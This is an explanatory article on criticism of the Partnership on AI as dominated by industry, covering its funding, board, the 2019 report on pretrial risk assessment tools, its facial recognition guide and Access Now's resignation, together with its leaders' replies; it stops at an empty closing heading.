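# Criticism of the Partnership on AI as industry-dominated, and its leaders' defence

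## Who founded, funds and governs the Partnership on AI

The Partnership on AI (PAI) is a nonprofit in San Francisco that publishes research and recommendations on developing and using artificial intelligence responsibly. Large technology companies founded it in 2016. Universities, charities, news organisations and rights groups have since joined them as members, which PAI calls "Partners". PAI calls itself a multistakeholder organisation, meaning one in which companies, civil society groups, academics and sometimes governments work out positions together. It is separate from the Global Partnership on AI, whose members are governments.

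Much of the argument about PAI concerns how much say civil society groups have in it. These groups are nonprofits independent of government and business, such as rights and consumer organisations. Some critics, among them the researcher Rodrigo Ochigame, accuse PAI of ethics washing, which means using the language or institutions of ethics to deflect criticism and avoid binding rules. Critics also object that PAI has no enforcement power, meaning the ability to check whether members follow a rule and penalise those that don't. The digital rights group Access Now resigned its membership in October 2020. PAI's leaders answer that companies change only when they meet with their critics. Who is right depends a good deal on who pays for PAI and who decides what it publishes.

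### Founding and leadership

Amazon, Facebook, Google (with DeepMind, the AI laboratory it had bought in 2014), IBM and Microsoft launched the Partnership on AI in September 2016. Fortune (2016) pointed out that these companies increasingly used AI to compete with one another in areas such as consumer electronics. Quartz wrote in *Facebook, Google, Amazon, IBM, and Microsoft created a partnership* that a large part of the group's mission was to ease fears, but also credited the group with creating a formal way to share ideas on transparency and ethics.

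Apple joined a few months later. Its representative, Tom Gruber, a co-founder of the company that made Siri, joined the board in January 2017 along with six others, according to Campus Technology's *Apple, UC Berkeley, Arizona State U, Others Join Board* (2017).

PAI hired its first executive director, Terah Lyons, in October 2017. She had worked on AI policy in the Obama White House. Xconomy's *Partnership on AI Taps Obama Administration Tech Adviser as Director* reported that PAI had 32 existing members at that point and 21 new ones, including Amnesty International and the chipmaker Nvidia. By the end of 2019, PAI had more than a hundred members in 13 countries, according to its *PAI 2019 Annual Report* (2020).

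Lyons left early in 2021. PAI's tax filing lists her as executive director through January, and Rebecca Finlay, then acting executive director, announced the departure on 12 February in *Partnership on AI 2020 Annual Report* (Finlay, 2021). Finlay became chief executive the same year and still holds the post.

### Where the money comes from

PAI started with multi-year grants from the six companies. According to PAI's *Transparency and Governance* page, each company that joins now makes an annual charitable contribution, and charitable foundations supply the rest of the donations. PAI does not state the size of the company contributions there. An earlier version of the page listed the foundations at the time as Luminate, MacArthur, Pivotal Ventures, Ford, Knight and Sloan.

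PAI treats "primary corporate funding" as general operating support, so a company cannot attach its gift to a particular project. The stated purpose is to keep corporate funders from gaining undue influence over PAI's agenda or particular programmes. The rule covers only "primary" funding, which leaves room for companies to give other money for specific purposes. In 2020, PAI reported that DeepMind had funded a PAI fellowship to study diversity and inclusion in the AI industry. In December 2024, PAI announced a fund with Microsoft to support a new AI expert group. Neither arrangement is evidence that the company influenced any findings, and PAI undertook to publish the results of the DeepMind fellowship. But both tied a founder's money to a named purpose, which the general rule is meant to avoid.

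The Partnership on AI put the corporate share of its 2025 budget at 53%, with the other 47% from philanthropy. Its tax returns don't give this split for the Lyons years. Form 990, the annual return that American charities file, reports gifts from companies and foundations together as contributions, and the public copy does not have to name the donors. The totals below, in millions of dollars, come from ProPublica's *Partnership On Ai To Benefit People And Society*, part of a database of charities' filings.

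| Year | Revenue | Spending | Surplus or deficit | Net assets at year end |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 2017 | 7.45 | 0.83 | +6.63 | 6.63 |
| 2018 | 10.25 | 2.99 | +7.26 | 13.89 |
| 2019 | 6.14 | 7.25 | −1.10 | 12.78 |
| 2020 | 7.72 | 8.48 | −0.76 | 12.02 |
| 2021 | 6.02 | 8.48 | −2.46 | 9.56 |
| 2022 | 6.58 | 8.00 | −1.42 | 8.14 |
| 2023 | 6.46 | 8.00 | −1.55 | 6.59 |
| 2024 | 9.02 | 8.37 | +0.65 | 7.24 |

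PAI took in $17.7 million in 2017 and 2018, its first two reporting years, and spent $3.8 million. It then ran a deficit every year from 2019 to 2023, using $7.3 million of its reserves to cover about 18% of its spending. Money from the first two years was therefore still paying for PAI's work in 2023. Much of that money probably came from the founders' start-up grants, though the totals alone cannot prove that.

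To keep its status as a public charity, PAI has to show the tax authority that it does not depend on a few large donors. Donations from any one company, individual or private foundation count as "public" support only up to 2% of PAI's total support over five years. Partnership on AI's *Return of Organization Exempt From Income Tax* (2026) reports total support of $35.0 million for 2020 to 2024, which puts the cap at about $700,000 per donor. Of the $33.3 million in contributions, $15.0 million was above the cap. Counting the first $700,000 from at least one such donor as well, donors who exceeded the cap gave at least 47% of all contributions.

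PAI still passed easily, with 52% public support against a required third. The calculation doesn't distinguish between Microsoft and the MacArthur Foundation, since the cap applies to both, and it covers only the last full year of Lyons's tenure. It does show that PAI relies heavily on a few large donors.

### Who sits on the board

Under PAI's bylaws, companies and nonprofit organisations hold equal numbers of board seats. Each group initially held six, with Google and DeepMind sharing one seat that rotates between them every year. The board has since grown, and PAI's return for 2024 lists eighteen directors.

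The Partnership on AI (PAI) describes its board's role as fiduciary and supervisory. Directors approve every membership application and the overall research and strategic framework, but they do not decide the substance or outcome of individual projects. PAI says this limit keeps directors from dictating results, even where a recommendation conflicts with the founding companies' profit interests.

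In her testimony to Congress, *Written Testimony of Terah Lyons*, Lyons (2018) described the equal split as balanced governance and said that members would contribute to PAI's decisions but "never individually dictate" them. The working groups, where members discussed subjects such as fairness or the effects of automation on jobs, followed the same principle, with one co-chair from a company and one from a nonprofit.

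The bylaws, however, balance two legal categories, and "nonprofit" covers much more than civil society groups. Of the first six nonprofit directors, Carol Rose came from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), a rights group. Two others were university professors, one was an economist who had advised President Obama, and Eric Sears came from the MacArthur Foundation, which also funded PAI. The sixth was Dario Amodei, then a research scientist at OpenAI. His seat counted towards the nonprofit half because OpenAI was a nonprofit at the time, but OpenAI also developed AI, and Campus Technology listed two of PAI's founders, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services, among OpenAI's supporters.

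The founding companies have also kept their seats on the board. Partnership on AI's *Our Team*, in a version from before the latest changes, lists directors from all of the original corporate funders (Apple, Amazon, DeepMind, IBM, Microsoft and Meta, formerly Facebook), as well as from Intel and Capital One. In 2025 the Partnership on AI appointed three more directors, one from Google DeepMind, one from IBM, and Christina Colclough, founder of The Why Not Lab, whom PAI presented as bringing expertise in workers' rights, among other things.

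For years, the chair also came from a founding company. Every filing from 2017 to 2023 lists Eric Horvitz of Microsoft as chair, and Jerremy Holland of Apple succeeded him. In 2026, the Partnership on AI appointed Jatin Aythora, director of research and development at the BBC, as chair. The new vice-chairs are Premkumar Natarajan, chief scientist of the bank Capital One, and Nicol Turner Lee, founder of the AI Equity Lab. For the first time since Lyons arrived, nobody from a founding company holds any of these three posts. Holland remains as chair emeritus.

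### What members promise

PAI asks its members to accept eight principles, which its *Tenets* says they "believe in and endeavor to uphold". Most are statements of belief or intention. For example, members will "seek to ensure" that AI benefits as many people as possible, are committed to open research, and believe that AI systems should be understandable to people. In the most demanding clause, under the sixth tenet, members undertake to oppose uses of AI "that would violate international conventions or human rights".

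Even that clause leaves a member to judge its own conduct. The tenets include no complaints procedure, audit or grounds for expulsion. The fourth tenet states that AI research and development should be accountable to a broad range of stakeholders, but it does not specify whom a member must answer to. When the Chinese search company Baidu joined in October 2018, The Verge (2018) reported that membership involved no legally binding promises. Quartz had written at the launch two years earlier that it was still unclear what role PAI would play if a member violated its ethics.

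PAI's published recommendations are also voluntary, and an organisation may ignore them without legal penalty. PAI's board votes on admission and can refuse an applicant, but nothing in the tenets lets PAI check a member company's products or penalise it for ignoring advice. The critics are therefore right that PAI lacks enforcement power, but whether it can change what companies do without that power remains an open question.

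Loose terms make it easier to gather a wide membership. The Partnership on AI's 2025 list includes Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI alongside the ACLU, the free-expression group Article 19 and the AI Now Institute, a research group known for criticising the industry. Baidu and Amnesty International joined earlier but are no longer listed.

### Money, votes and the choice of words

"Industry-dominated" can mean several things, and the equal board is an answer to only one of them.

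The Partnership on AI (PAI) does not let companies earmark their main contributions, so a company that dislikes a project cannot withdraw the funds for it. It can leave altogether, or let PAI's managers worry that it might. Corporate money made up 53% of revenue in 2025, and at the end of 2024 PAI's net assets came to roughly ten months of spending. If several large companies left together, PAI would survive for a while but would have to shrink. Changing the split of board seats would not prevent this. Philanthropic money is better protection, such as the $500,000 that PAI recently received from Humanity AI, a coalition of foundations.

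PAI's board is split equally between company and nonprofit directors, so the company directors cannot outvote the nonprofit directors on strategy or on whom to admit. But if decisions go by simple majority and each half votes together, the nonprofit directors cannot pass anything the companies oppose either. Each side therefore has a veto, which most helps those who are content with things as they are. Half the seats may not be enough for a critic who wants PAI to adopt a red line, meaning a call to ban some use of AI outright.

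The board influences PAI's choice of topics and the wording of its reports only by approving the overall strategy, and PAI's own rule keeps directors out of the content of projects. Staff (28 people in 2024, down from 38 in 2020) and the members who take part settle the details, including which questions PAI takes up, who writes the first draft, and whether a report recommends a ban or a set of safeguards. A large company can assign salaried employees to a working group for months, while a small rights group may have one person covering all of technology policy. Having an equal number of directors does little for such a group if it cannot spare anyone to comment on drafts. Lyons conceded in 2018 that participation was a problem, telling Congress that civil society organisations "face unique challenges" in supporting work that is often voluntary, and said that PAI was developing a programme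 to help them.

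## The charge of ethics washing and the dispute over pretrial risk assessment

The most detailed public account of how PAI decides the wording of a recommendation comes from a dispute in 2018 and 2019 over software that helps judges decide whom to jail before trial. Rodrigo Ochigame, a researcher at one of PAI's member organisations, took part in the dispute and later used it to argue that PAI served the companies that founded it. Other scholars had criticised the technology industry's ethics programmes more generally.

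### Ethics washing in general

In *Ethics as an escape from regulation*, Ben Wagner (2018) argued that governments and companies had begun to offer ethics as a soft alternative to law. People can go to court over a legal right but not over an ethical commitment. In one example, he described a conference panel where a member of DeepMind's ethics team kept stressing how ethically the company behaved, yet blamed the British government for the sharing of 1.6 million people's health data without a legal basis. In *Real or artificial?*, O’Brien and Lerman (2019) of the Associated Press quoted him describing ethics washing as "a new form of self-regulation without calling it that by name".

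Wagner's essay does not mention PAI, but it lists six minimum conditions for taking an ethics initiative seriously. The initiative's organisers should involve outsiders early and regularly, accept independent oversight, explain how they reach decisions and justify their choice of values. They should not treat ethics as a substitute for human rights, and should state what happens when their commitments conflict with the law. PAI does best on the first condition, since more than half its members were nonprofits by 2019. It does badly on the second, because its tenets do not provide for any outside check on members.

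In *The Contestation of Tech Ethics*, Ben Green (2021) finds three weaknesses in corporate ethics generally: the principles are vague and unenforceable, they direct attention to how engineers design a product rather than whether anyone should build it, and companies adopt whatever ethics fits their existing business. Green writes that PAI's civil society members "do not appear to have significant influence", citing Access Now's resignation, and elsewhere he repeats Ochigame's account. He therefore adds a theory of why PAI might disappoint, but no new evidence that it did.

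In *From Ethics Washing to Ethics Bashing* (2020), Elettra Bietti warned that this kind of criticism can go too far and trivialise ethics and moral philosophy.

### Ochigame's three options

Ochigame spent 14 months as a graduate student researcher in the AI ethics group of Joichi (Joi) Ito, director of the MIT Media Lab, which was a member of PAI. He left the group in August 2019, when Ito apologised for taking money from the sex offender Jeffrey Epstein. That December he published his account in The Intercept as *The Invention of “Ethical AI”* (2019).

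He distinguished three ways for governments to treat a controversial technology. They can pass no law and leave ethics voluntary, pass moderate rules that encourage or require technical adjustments without greatly reducing profits, or restrict or ban the technology. He argued that companies tend to support the first two and oppose the third. Large companies may prefer moderate rules to none, because they can afford specialist compliance teams more easily than smaller competitors.

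On this view, even sincere and technically correct ethics research can benefit a company if it keeps people discussing how to make a technology fairer when they might otherwise discuss whether to allow it. Ochigame thought PAI had done this with pretrial risk assessment tools, which score a defendant's likelihood of reoffending or missing court.

### The statement on S.B. 10

In 2018 California passed S.B. 10, a law that would have abolished cash bail, the system under which defendants pay for their release before trial. Each county would instead have had to use a risk assessment tool. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital rights group, explained that the tools would sort everyone arrested into low, medium or high risk. The state's Judicial Council had to write rules for how courts used the results. Its *Criminal Procedure* (2018) invited comments on two draft rules by 14 December.

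That November, PAI's staff asked academic members to contribute to a joint statement to the Council. "We believe there is room to impact this legislation," they wrote, according to The Intercept.

Ochigame and three Media Lab colleagues objected in December. Their research had led them to oppose the tools outright and to reject technical fixes meant to make them fair. Such tools usually learn from records of arrests, convictions and imprisonment, which are a poor guide to how people behave. One colleague complained in an internal email that PAI's draft seemed to "validate" the tools by treating the problem as a technical one that better data could solve. Another called the statement weak.

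A third colleague agreed with Ochigame that PAI's association with the ACLU, MIT and other nonprofits "practically ends up serving a legitimating function". The charge was that this association made PAI's advice look like something the industry and its critics agreed on, even if the critics had lost the argument within PAI. "Neither ACLU nor MIT nor any non-profit has any power in PAI," the colleague wrote.

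PAI members could still speak for themselves. Human Rights Watch (2018), then a member, told the Judicial Council that it opposed S.B. 10, partly because the law required pretrial risk assessment tools, and that the draft rules contained "no meaningful safeguards" against their abuse. EFF, also a member, filed its own comments. Logan Koepke, writing for the research group Upturn, the AI Now Institute and others, argued in *Comments to California Judicial Council on S.B. 10 and Pretrial Risk Information* that the rules needed significant changes to protect civil rights. An official who read these submissions could hardly have thought that PAI spoke for all its members. But the submissions don't answer the complaint about power, because the organisations did not need PAI's agreement to send them.

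Ochigame urged Ito to leave PAI, say so publicly and form a rival alliance. Ito shared some of the concern. He wrote to David Siegel, co-chair of the hedge fund Two Sigma, that civil society was not well represented in industry groups and that PAI's people "water down stuff we try to say" against algorithms that seem to work badly, such as risk scores for bail. In January 2019 he met Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind and PAI's founding co-chair. According to Ochigame, they discussed how promoting AI ethics had turned into "whitewashing", though both said they had begun with better intentions.

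The Media Lab stayed in PAI because, according to Ochigame, the alliances between companies and academics were too convenient to give up. He noted that Ito voiced moral concerns to executives while asking them for money.

Ochigame took part in this dispute and volunteered with Critical Resistance, one of the groups campaigning against the tools. He chose which private messages to quote, left his colleagues unnamed and included no reply from PAI. Ito and Suleyman did not respond to his requests for comment. Ito's message is still good evidence, because the head of a member organisation was complaining in private about a body he chose to remain in. But none of the messages Ochigame quotes comes from a company asking for softer wording, and the draft he describes came from PAI's staff.

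### Whether PAI lobbied

Ochigame also used the staff's request to challenge PAI's claim that it does not lobby. Lyons had testified to Congress in April 2018 that PAI was "not a lobbying organization" but intended to be "a resource to policymakers", for instance through research on AI and AI policy. Ochigame accepted that PAI might fall below the legal threshold for registering as a lobbyist, but wrote that it had "certainly sought to influence legislation".

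Lyons's claim holds up in the narrow legal sense of "lobbying". California had already passed S.B. 10, so there was no vote left to influence, and the Judicial Council had asked the public for comments. American tax law does not treat a charity's comments to a judicial body on its rules as lobbying. But Ochigame has a point in the ordinary sense of the word, since PAI's staff wanted to change how a law would work and said so.

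PAI continued to advise governments after that. In 2019 Lyons signed a letter to the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the US standards agency, urging "caution, introspection, and further study" before governments deploy AI in sensitive areas. The letter took a policy position, which goes further than the phrase "resource to policymakers" suggests. It also called for more restraint, which is hard to reconcile with Ochigame's claim that PAI's recommendations "aligned consistently with the corporate agenda".

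### What PAI published in April 2019

Ochigame writes that PAI's staff made one concession to their critics, noting in "the final version of the statement" that many experts think it is unjust to detain anyone on a risk score alone, without an individual hearing. He does not say where that version appeared.

The Partnership on AI's *Artificial Intelligence Research and Ethics Community Calls for Standards in Criminal Justice* (2019), a press release of 26 April for PAI's first research report, contains the sentence Ochigame quotes, except that the words "justly" and "be" are in a different order. His list of the topics in the statement also matches the press release. The "final version" is therefore almost certainly the April report, as PAI announced it, not an earlier letter to the Judicial Council. PAI could have used the same wording in such a letter, but Ochigame does not say that it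 sent the Council anything before the December deadline.

Ochigame quotes the list of topics but leaves out the recommendation that immediately follows it. There, PAI said policymakers could either "avoid using risk assessments altogether" when deciding whom to jail, or work out standards that would meet the report's requirements.

The Partnership on AI's *Report on Algorithmic Risk Assessment Tools in the U.S. Criminal Justice System* contains ten minimum requirements, which PAI called "largely unfulfilled".

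| | Requirement | Reason or example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Training data must measure what the tool is meant to predict | Arrests stand in for crimes, yet police arrest Black Americans for marijuana possession far more often than white Americans, despite similar use |
| 2 | Developers must measure and reduce bias | Leaving out race does not help if other questions, such as how many of a defendant's friends have an arrest record, act as a substitute for it |
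| 3 | Tools must keep different predictions apart | Many tools combine the risk of missing court with the risk of rearrest, though the causes and remedies differ |
| 4 | Users must be able to interpret the predictions | On one five-point scale, only 35% of defendants at the highest level missed court or faced rearrest before trial |
| 5 | Tools should show how certain they are | A "60% risk" might mean 55 to 65%, or 30 to 90% |
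| 6 | Users must attend training | Judges, lawyers and clerks need to know the tools' limits and how to challenge a score |
| 7 | Tools must reflect public policy goals | The cut-off for "high risk" affects how many people go to jail, so toolmakers should not choose it alone |
| 8 | Designs and training data must be open to criticism | Governments should not use tools whose makers keep them closed as trade secrets |
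| 9 | Tools must keep records that allow a challenge | Defendants need to see and contest the information behind their score |
| 10 | Jurisdictions must monitor tools in use | An independent body should oversee regular, published audits |

The second requirement takes much more than better data. As the Partnership on AI explained, predictions can be biased even when the data are accurate, and two common definitions of fairness usually conflict. Suppose that in each of two groups, 60% of the people a tool labels "high risk" go on to reoffend, against 20% of those it labels "low risk". The labels then mean the same thing for both groups, a property called calibration. Suppose also that the tool labels 50 out of 100 people in the first group as high risk, but only 20 out of 100 in the second. Among people who would not reoffend, it wrongly labels 20 out of 60 in the first group (33%) as high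 risk, and 8 out of 72 in the second (11%). Making those error rates equal would generally mean giving up calibration.

More data cannot settle which kind of fairness matters more, and PAI described the choice as a question of law, policy and ethics as well as a technical one. So the Media Lab's complaint about treating the problem as purely technical may have been a fair criticism of the draft, but it does not apply to the published report. PAI also told officials to compare the tools, where possible, with other reforms and not just with cash bail or judges' unaided decisions, which might lead a state to decide that it did not need a tool.

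Some 30 to 40 member organisations suggested changes or wrote parts of the text. An "overwhelming majority" of the experts PAI consulted agreed that current tools were not ready to help decide on detention without an individual hearing. PAI made a stronger claim in its press release, which left out the condition about a hearing and said the tools were "not ready for decisions to incarcerate human beings". PAI also said that no existing tool would meet properly set standards on all ten points.

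The contributors disagreed on whether a better tool could ever justify detaining someone without a hearing. The Partnership on AI acknowledged that some members objected on principle and that no improvement in accuracy would change this. These members thought a court should judge each defendant individually, whereas a score depends on how other people with similar characteristics have behaved. Peter Eckersley, who worked on the report at PAI, wrote on his website that the group found "numerous grave problems" and agreed on the requirements, but not on whether it would ever be appropriate to use such systems.

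PAI offered officials a choice between Ochigame's second and third options, which were to adjust the tools or to stop using them to jail people. This position was much more critical than his article suggests, but PAI did not call for a ban. An official who wanted to keep a tool could improve it and cite PAI in support. PAI recorded that many of its members feared this, and worried that governments would set standards "with the aim of being easy to meet".

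It is hard to know why PAI stopped short of a ban. Alice Xiang, one of its researchers, declined to tell VentureBeat which organisations had contributed directly. In the report, PAI tried to balance the views of members who thought nobody could remove historical bias from the data against those of members who thought an algorithm could do better than biased judges. People who wanted fewer defendants in jail were also divided, and some advocates of bail reform had supported S.B. 10. The compromise may simply reflect that disagreement, but without the drafts and the contributors' names, outsiders cannot rule out company pressure.

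### How supporters of the tools took it

Arnold Ventures, a funder of these tools, welcomed the report four days after publication. Its *Statement of Support for Partnership on AI's Risk Assessment Recommendations* (2019) agreed with "the list of principles" and called PAI's recommendations an important step. It then defended the organisation's own tool, the Public Safety Assessment, noting that the organisation had published the formula and stressed training and judicial discretion. The statement did not mention PAI's advice to consider abandoning the tools, or PAI's view that none of them met the standard.

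Arnold Ventures' response is the best evidence for the critics' fear of legitimation, since a backer of the tools could treat a damning report as a list of improvements it was already making. But it shows only how Arnold Ventures chose to read the report. Koepke of Upturn, who had criticised the California rules, also welcomed the report but drew the opposite conclusion. In a comment for PAI's press release, he said that to his knowledge no American jurisdiction came close to meeting the report's ten requirements.

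S.B. 10 never took effect. The bail bond industry paid for a referendum that put the law on hold in January 2019, three months before PAI's report appeared, and voters rejected the law in November 2020. Courts still use the tools. The Judicial Council of California (2025) told legislators that the state's courts must have their pretrial tools validated at least every three years, and that the council must report on the tools' accuracy by gender, race and ethnicity. The council also opposed a bill on automated decisions, partly because it thought the bill would take the tools away from courts (*Senate Floor Alert*, 2025). California has therefore ended up with Ochigame's second option, though there is no evidence that PAI's report contributed to this.

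### Lyons on fig leaves and vetoes

Lyons answered the ethics washing charge in a 2019 interview with VentureBeat, some months before Ochigame's article. She accepted that people might see PAI as "a fig leaf for industry", but said they should look at its work, which in her view tended to challenge the industry's biases. She argued that large-scale change requires the most powerful institutions to sit at the table with the least powerful.

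The April report supports her up to a point. It is detailed and critical, and a body that existed only to reassure the public would have had little reason to write it. But, as Ochigame pointed out, none of the major companies in PAI sold pretrial risk assessment tools, so its founders had little to lose from the criticism. Xiang gave a respectable reason for starting with criminal justice, which was that people's liberty is at stake, but the choice still made PAI's first research report a weak test of its independence from the companies.

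Lyons also said that PAI "was not created by the corporate communications arms of these companies". Its founders were leading AI researchers who had known one another for years. Ochigame's own evidence supports her claim. In a message to his group, Ito recalled that Suleyman, when setting up PAI, had meant it to be "much more substantive" than whitewashing. But Ito thought it had since taken "the trajectory that these things take". Ochigame's argument also does not depend on anyone's motives, because an organisation that researchers start in good faith can still serve their employers.

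Her third answer was that companies "can't veto our work" just because it might embarrass them. Nothing in the S.B. 10 affair contradicts this, but the Media Lab was complaining about dilution. When dozens of organisations have to agree on a text, any of them can weaken it without a formal veto by holding out for milder wording. Nonprofits that can't afford to take part, a problem Lyons raised again in the interview, are badly placed to resist. A report on something the founders did sell, such as facial recognition, would have been a harder test of the no-veto claim.

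## Access Now's resignation and the influence of civil society groups

PAI took up facial recognition, which Amazon and Microsoft sold and several rights groups in PAI wanted governments to ban. It published a guide to how the technology works but took no position on its use, which Access Now cited as one of its reasons for resigning on 13 October 2020. Soon after the first rights groups joined, Xconomy had asked in *Partnership on AI Adds Corporate, NGO Members, Charts Initial Course* how much influence they would have on issues that threatened member companies' business interests.

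### What Access Now hoped for

Access Now had joined about a year earlier, saying in a statement that it wanted to help write evidence-based policies and "create and enforce accountability mechanisms" for harms to human rights. It described ethical principles as only a first step, to be followed by binding safeguards, and said a balance of business and civil society representatives was essential. In the statement, it did not mention facial recognition or ask PAI to support a ban.

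PAI could not enforce anything, so some disappointment was predictable, but Lyons had given rights groups reason to hope for more. She told VentureBeat in 2019 that companies would feel compelled to follow standards they had helped set, and that PAI was trying to develop other accountability mechanisms.

In its resignation letter, Access Now made three complaints:

- Civil society had "an increasingly smaller role" within PAI.
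- Access Now had not seen PAI change member companies' attitudes, or get them to consult civil society systematically.
- Members disagreed so deeply that PAI's publications were of little use to a group that wanted red lines, including a ban on facial recognition that enables mass surveillance.

Access Now gave no examples to support its claim that civil society's role was shrinking. Outsiders can't easily check the claim either, because PAI rarely discloses which members contributed to a paper. Access Now could report only what it had seen of companies' behaviour in one year, and a company might have changed something internally without telling it. But it was well placed to know whether companies were consulting groups like itself.

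### Who was in the room

In March 2019, some months before Access Now joined, The Guardian criticised the makeup of PAI's board and staff. PAI added two directors that May, according to Partnership on AI's *Welcoming New PAI Board Members* (2019). They were Angela Glover Blackwell, founder of PolicyLink, which works on policy for low-income people and communities of colour, and Ayanna Howard, a roboticist at Georgia Tech. The announcement does not mention the criticism, and PAI may have begun recruiting them before the article appeared.

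Lyons discussed the same problem in her 2019 interview. She called fixing the lack of diversity in AI "step zero", because that lack affects who makes the decisions. She also said PAI could not expect civil society groups to "show up" without payment and other support, since they had far less money than the technology companies. PAI called providing this support "capacity building". Lyons did not say how much PAI spent on it, and Access Now did not mention money in its letter. The MacArthur Foundation's *Leveraging Diversity to Advance Beneficial AI* puts the foundation's support for PAI since 2017 at $2.6 million, for general operations and event management, but does not specify whether any of this helped smaller members take part.

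Civil society groups made up a larger share of the Partnership on AI's membership after Access Now left. The Partnership (PAI) counted 52 nonprofits among its 98 members in February 2021. Its *2023 Annual Report* (2024) lists 74 civil society groups among 119 members. But PAI applies that label broadly, since the 74 include the foundation of BSA, a trade association for software companies, and OpenAI, which PAI had listed as an industry member three years earlier.

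The 2023 report lists fourteen directors on PAI's board, seven from Amazon, Apple, DeepMind, IBM, Intel, Meta and Microsoft, and none from a rights group. If PAI still divided its board equally between companies and nonprofits, OpenAI's director again counted as nonprofit. Esha Bhandari of the ACLU joined the board in 2024, according to Partnership on AI's *2024 Annual Report* (2025). The same report gives the corporate share of PAI's funding as 80%, compared with 53% the following year. But it prints the same percentages (80%, 14% and 6%) for both funding and spending, so one set may be a mistake.

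### The facial recognition deadlock

PAI held workshops on facial recognition between September 2019 and January 2020. They led to *Understanding Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), a short PAI guide aimed mainly at policymakers.

PAI distinguished two uses of the technology. Verification compares a face with one stored record, for example to check a passport. Identification searches a whole database for possible matches, as the police might do with a picture of a suspect. In both cases the software turns each face into a list of numbers and scores how similar two lists are, typically from 0 to 1. People decide how high a score must be to count as a match. With a low threshold, a police search returns more names, including more wrong ones, while a high threshold makes it more likely to miss the right person. PAI warned that even a score of 1 does not prove that two pictures show the same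 person.

Legislators need to know this whatever they think of the technology. PAI cited San Francisco, which had to amend its ban after accidentally outlawing the iPhones it gave to city employees. The guide also lists questions for sellers and buyers, such as whether people consented to being in the database, whether another method would achieve the same goal, and how sellers know who their customers are.

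But PAI put specific policy recommendations "out of the scope" of the guide. Its definition of facial recognition also excluded software that guesses a person's race, age or emotions, on the grounds that such software does not identify anyone. A ban based on that definition would not cover those uses.

Two of the groups that wanted tougher action still welcomed the guide. In Partnership on AI's *Industry and Civil Society Organizations Demystify Facial Recognition Systems* (2020), Access Now called it "an important contribution to the debate" but asked for red lines. Anna Bacciarelli of Amnesty International said PAI's meetings had been "critical in furthering Amnesty's analysis".

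The members probably could not have agreed on anything stronger. The ACLU, Amnesty and EFF had led or supported bans in major cities, state legislatures and Congress, VentureBeat reported, while Amazon and Microsoft were among the best-known sellers of the technology. Even if PAI had run its meetings fairly, paid small groups for their time and ignored its funders' wishes, Amazon and Microsoft would still have had a commercial reason to reject a ban, so a text that everyone accepted would probably not have included one.

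Access Now seems to have understood this, writing that PAI's outputs "cannot match or be brought in line with" its own positions and that it wanted to work where it could achieve the most. The mismatch was a good reason for Access Now to leave, but it is not evidence that companies controlled PAI.

However, PAI did not always need its members to agree. In the facial recognition guide, it said that it "makes independent determinations" and that nobody should read the text as the view of any particular member. Two months later, in April 2020, it published a paper arguing that officials should not use PATTERN, a tool that predicts rearrest, to choose which federal prisoners to move to home confinement during the pandemic. The US attorney general, William Barr, had told officials in March to consider PATTERN scores when making those decisions. An earlier version of the tool had put 30% of white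 men in the lowest risk category, but only 7% of Black men.

PAI could have published a similar paper on police use of facial recognition, at the risk of angering two of its founders. That risk shrank in June 2020. During the protests over racial justice, Microsoft, IBM and Amazon announced that they would stop or suspend sales of facial recognition to American police, according to The App Association (2020), a trade association. PAI could then have supported a pause without asking these companies for more than they had already promised. It still had no position when Access Now resigned in October.

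### Lyons's reply

Lyons told VentureBeat that changing how an industry behaves takes a long time. PAI had been running programmes for only two years, and reaching agreement among such different members was slow. She hoped that PAI's efforts to change companies' behaviour would produce results over the next year.

She also said companies were already making "incremental choices" because of PAI. As an example, she named the Deepfake Detection Challenge, a contest to build software that spots manipulated videos, in which Facebook and Microsoft took part. She said PAI's work on fairness, accountability and transparency had influenced how companies handled those issues internally, but declined to name the organisations involved.

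On facial recognition, Lyons said that PAI decided case by case where it could have the most impact. She said it would not always be "in the best position to take a stance", but could still supply evidence and help its members discuss difficult issues directly with one another.

Her point about time is a reasonable answer to the complaint that companies had not changed, since Access Now had been a member for only a year. It is less convincing on facial recognition, because more meetings were unlikely to reconcile companies selling the technology with people who wanted it banned, and PAI had responded to Barr's memo within about a month. Promising companies confidentiality may have helped them speak frankly, but it also prevented outsiders from checking whether they had changed.

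The case-by-case argument is stronger. In 2019, Lyons said that PAI chose its projects by asking what it could contribute that no other institution could. Rights groups were already campaigning for bans, whereas few organisations could get Amnesty and the companies selling the technology to work on a shared vocabulary. But a call for a temporary halt from a body that Amazon and Microsoft had helped to found would also have been a contribution no rights group could make.

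### Did the founders' interests decide PAI's position?

Ochigame's argument in The Intercept implies that PAI would make serious concessions to critics only where its founders had little to lose. PAI's work on pretrial risk assessment and facial recognition fits that prediction, but the two cases differ in other ways.

| | Pretrial risk assessment tools | Facial recognition |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Founders' interest | None of the major companies in PAI sold the tools | Amazon and Microsoft were leading sellers |
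| Uses | Helping to decide whom to jail before trial | Passport checks, building access, photo tagging, police searches and others |
| Members' views | Most experts PAI consulted thought current tools were not ready to justify detention without a hearing | Some members campaigned for bans while others sold the technology |
| What PAI published | Ten requirements, and the option of avoiding the tools altogether | Definitions and questions, with no policy recommendations |

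PAI may have said less about facial recognition because companies had money at stake. It may also have found it harder to make one recommendation for so many uses, or its members may have agreed less. Two cases are too few to tell these explanations apart. The explanations also overlap, because members may have agreed about pretrial tools as a result of none of the big companies selling them.

PAI's stand on PATTERN adds little evidence, since that was another criminal justice tool with no obvious connection to the founders' profits. Its silence on corporate power is more suggestive but still weak evidence, because an organisation with fewer than 40 staff leaves out many subjects. Lyons told VentureBeat that PAI had neither done research nor set up a steering committee on how AI concentrates power in technology companies. A week earlier, a congressional subcommittee had concluded that Amazon,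 Apple, Facebook and Google, all founders or early funders of PAI, were monopolies. PAI did have a project on sharing AI's economic benefits more widely.

A better test would be whether PAI called for restrictions on a product that earned its founders a lot of money. If it did, Ochigame's prediction would be wrong. The prediction would look much stronger if PAI repeatedly criticised other companies' products but not its founders'.

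### Who else left, and who stayed

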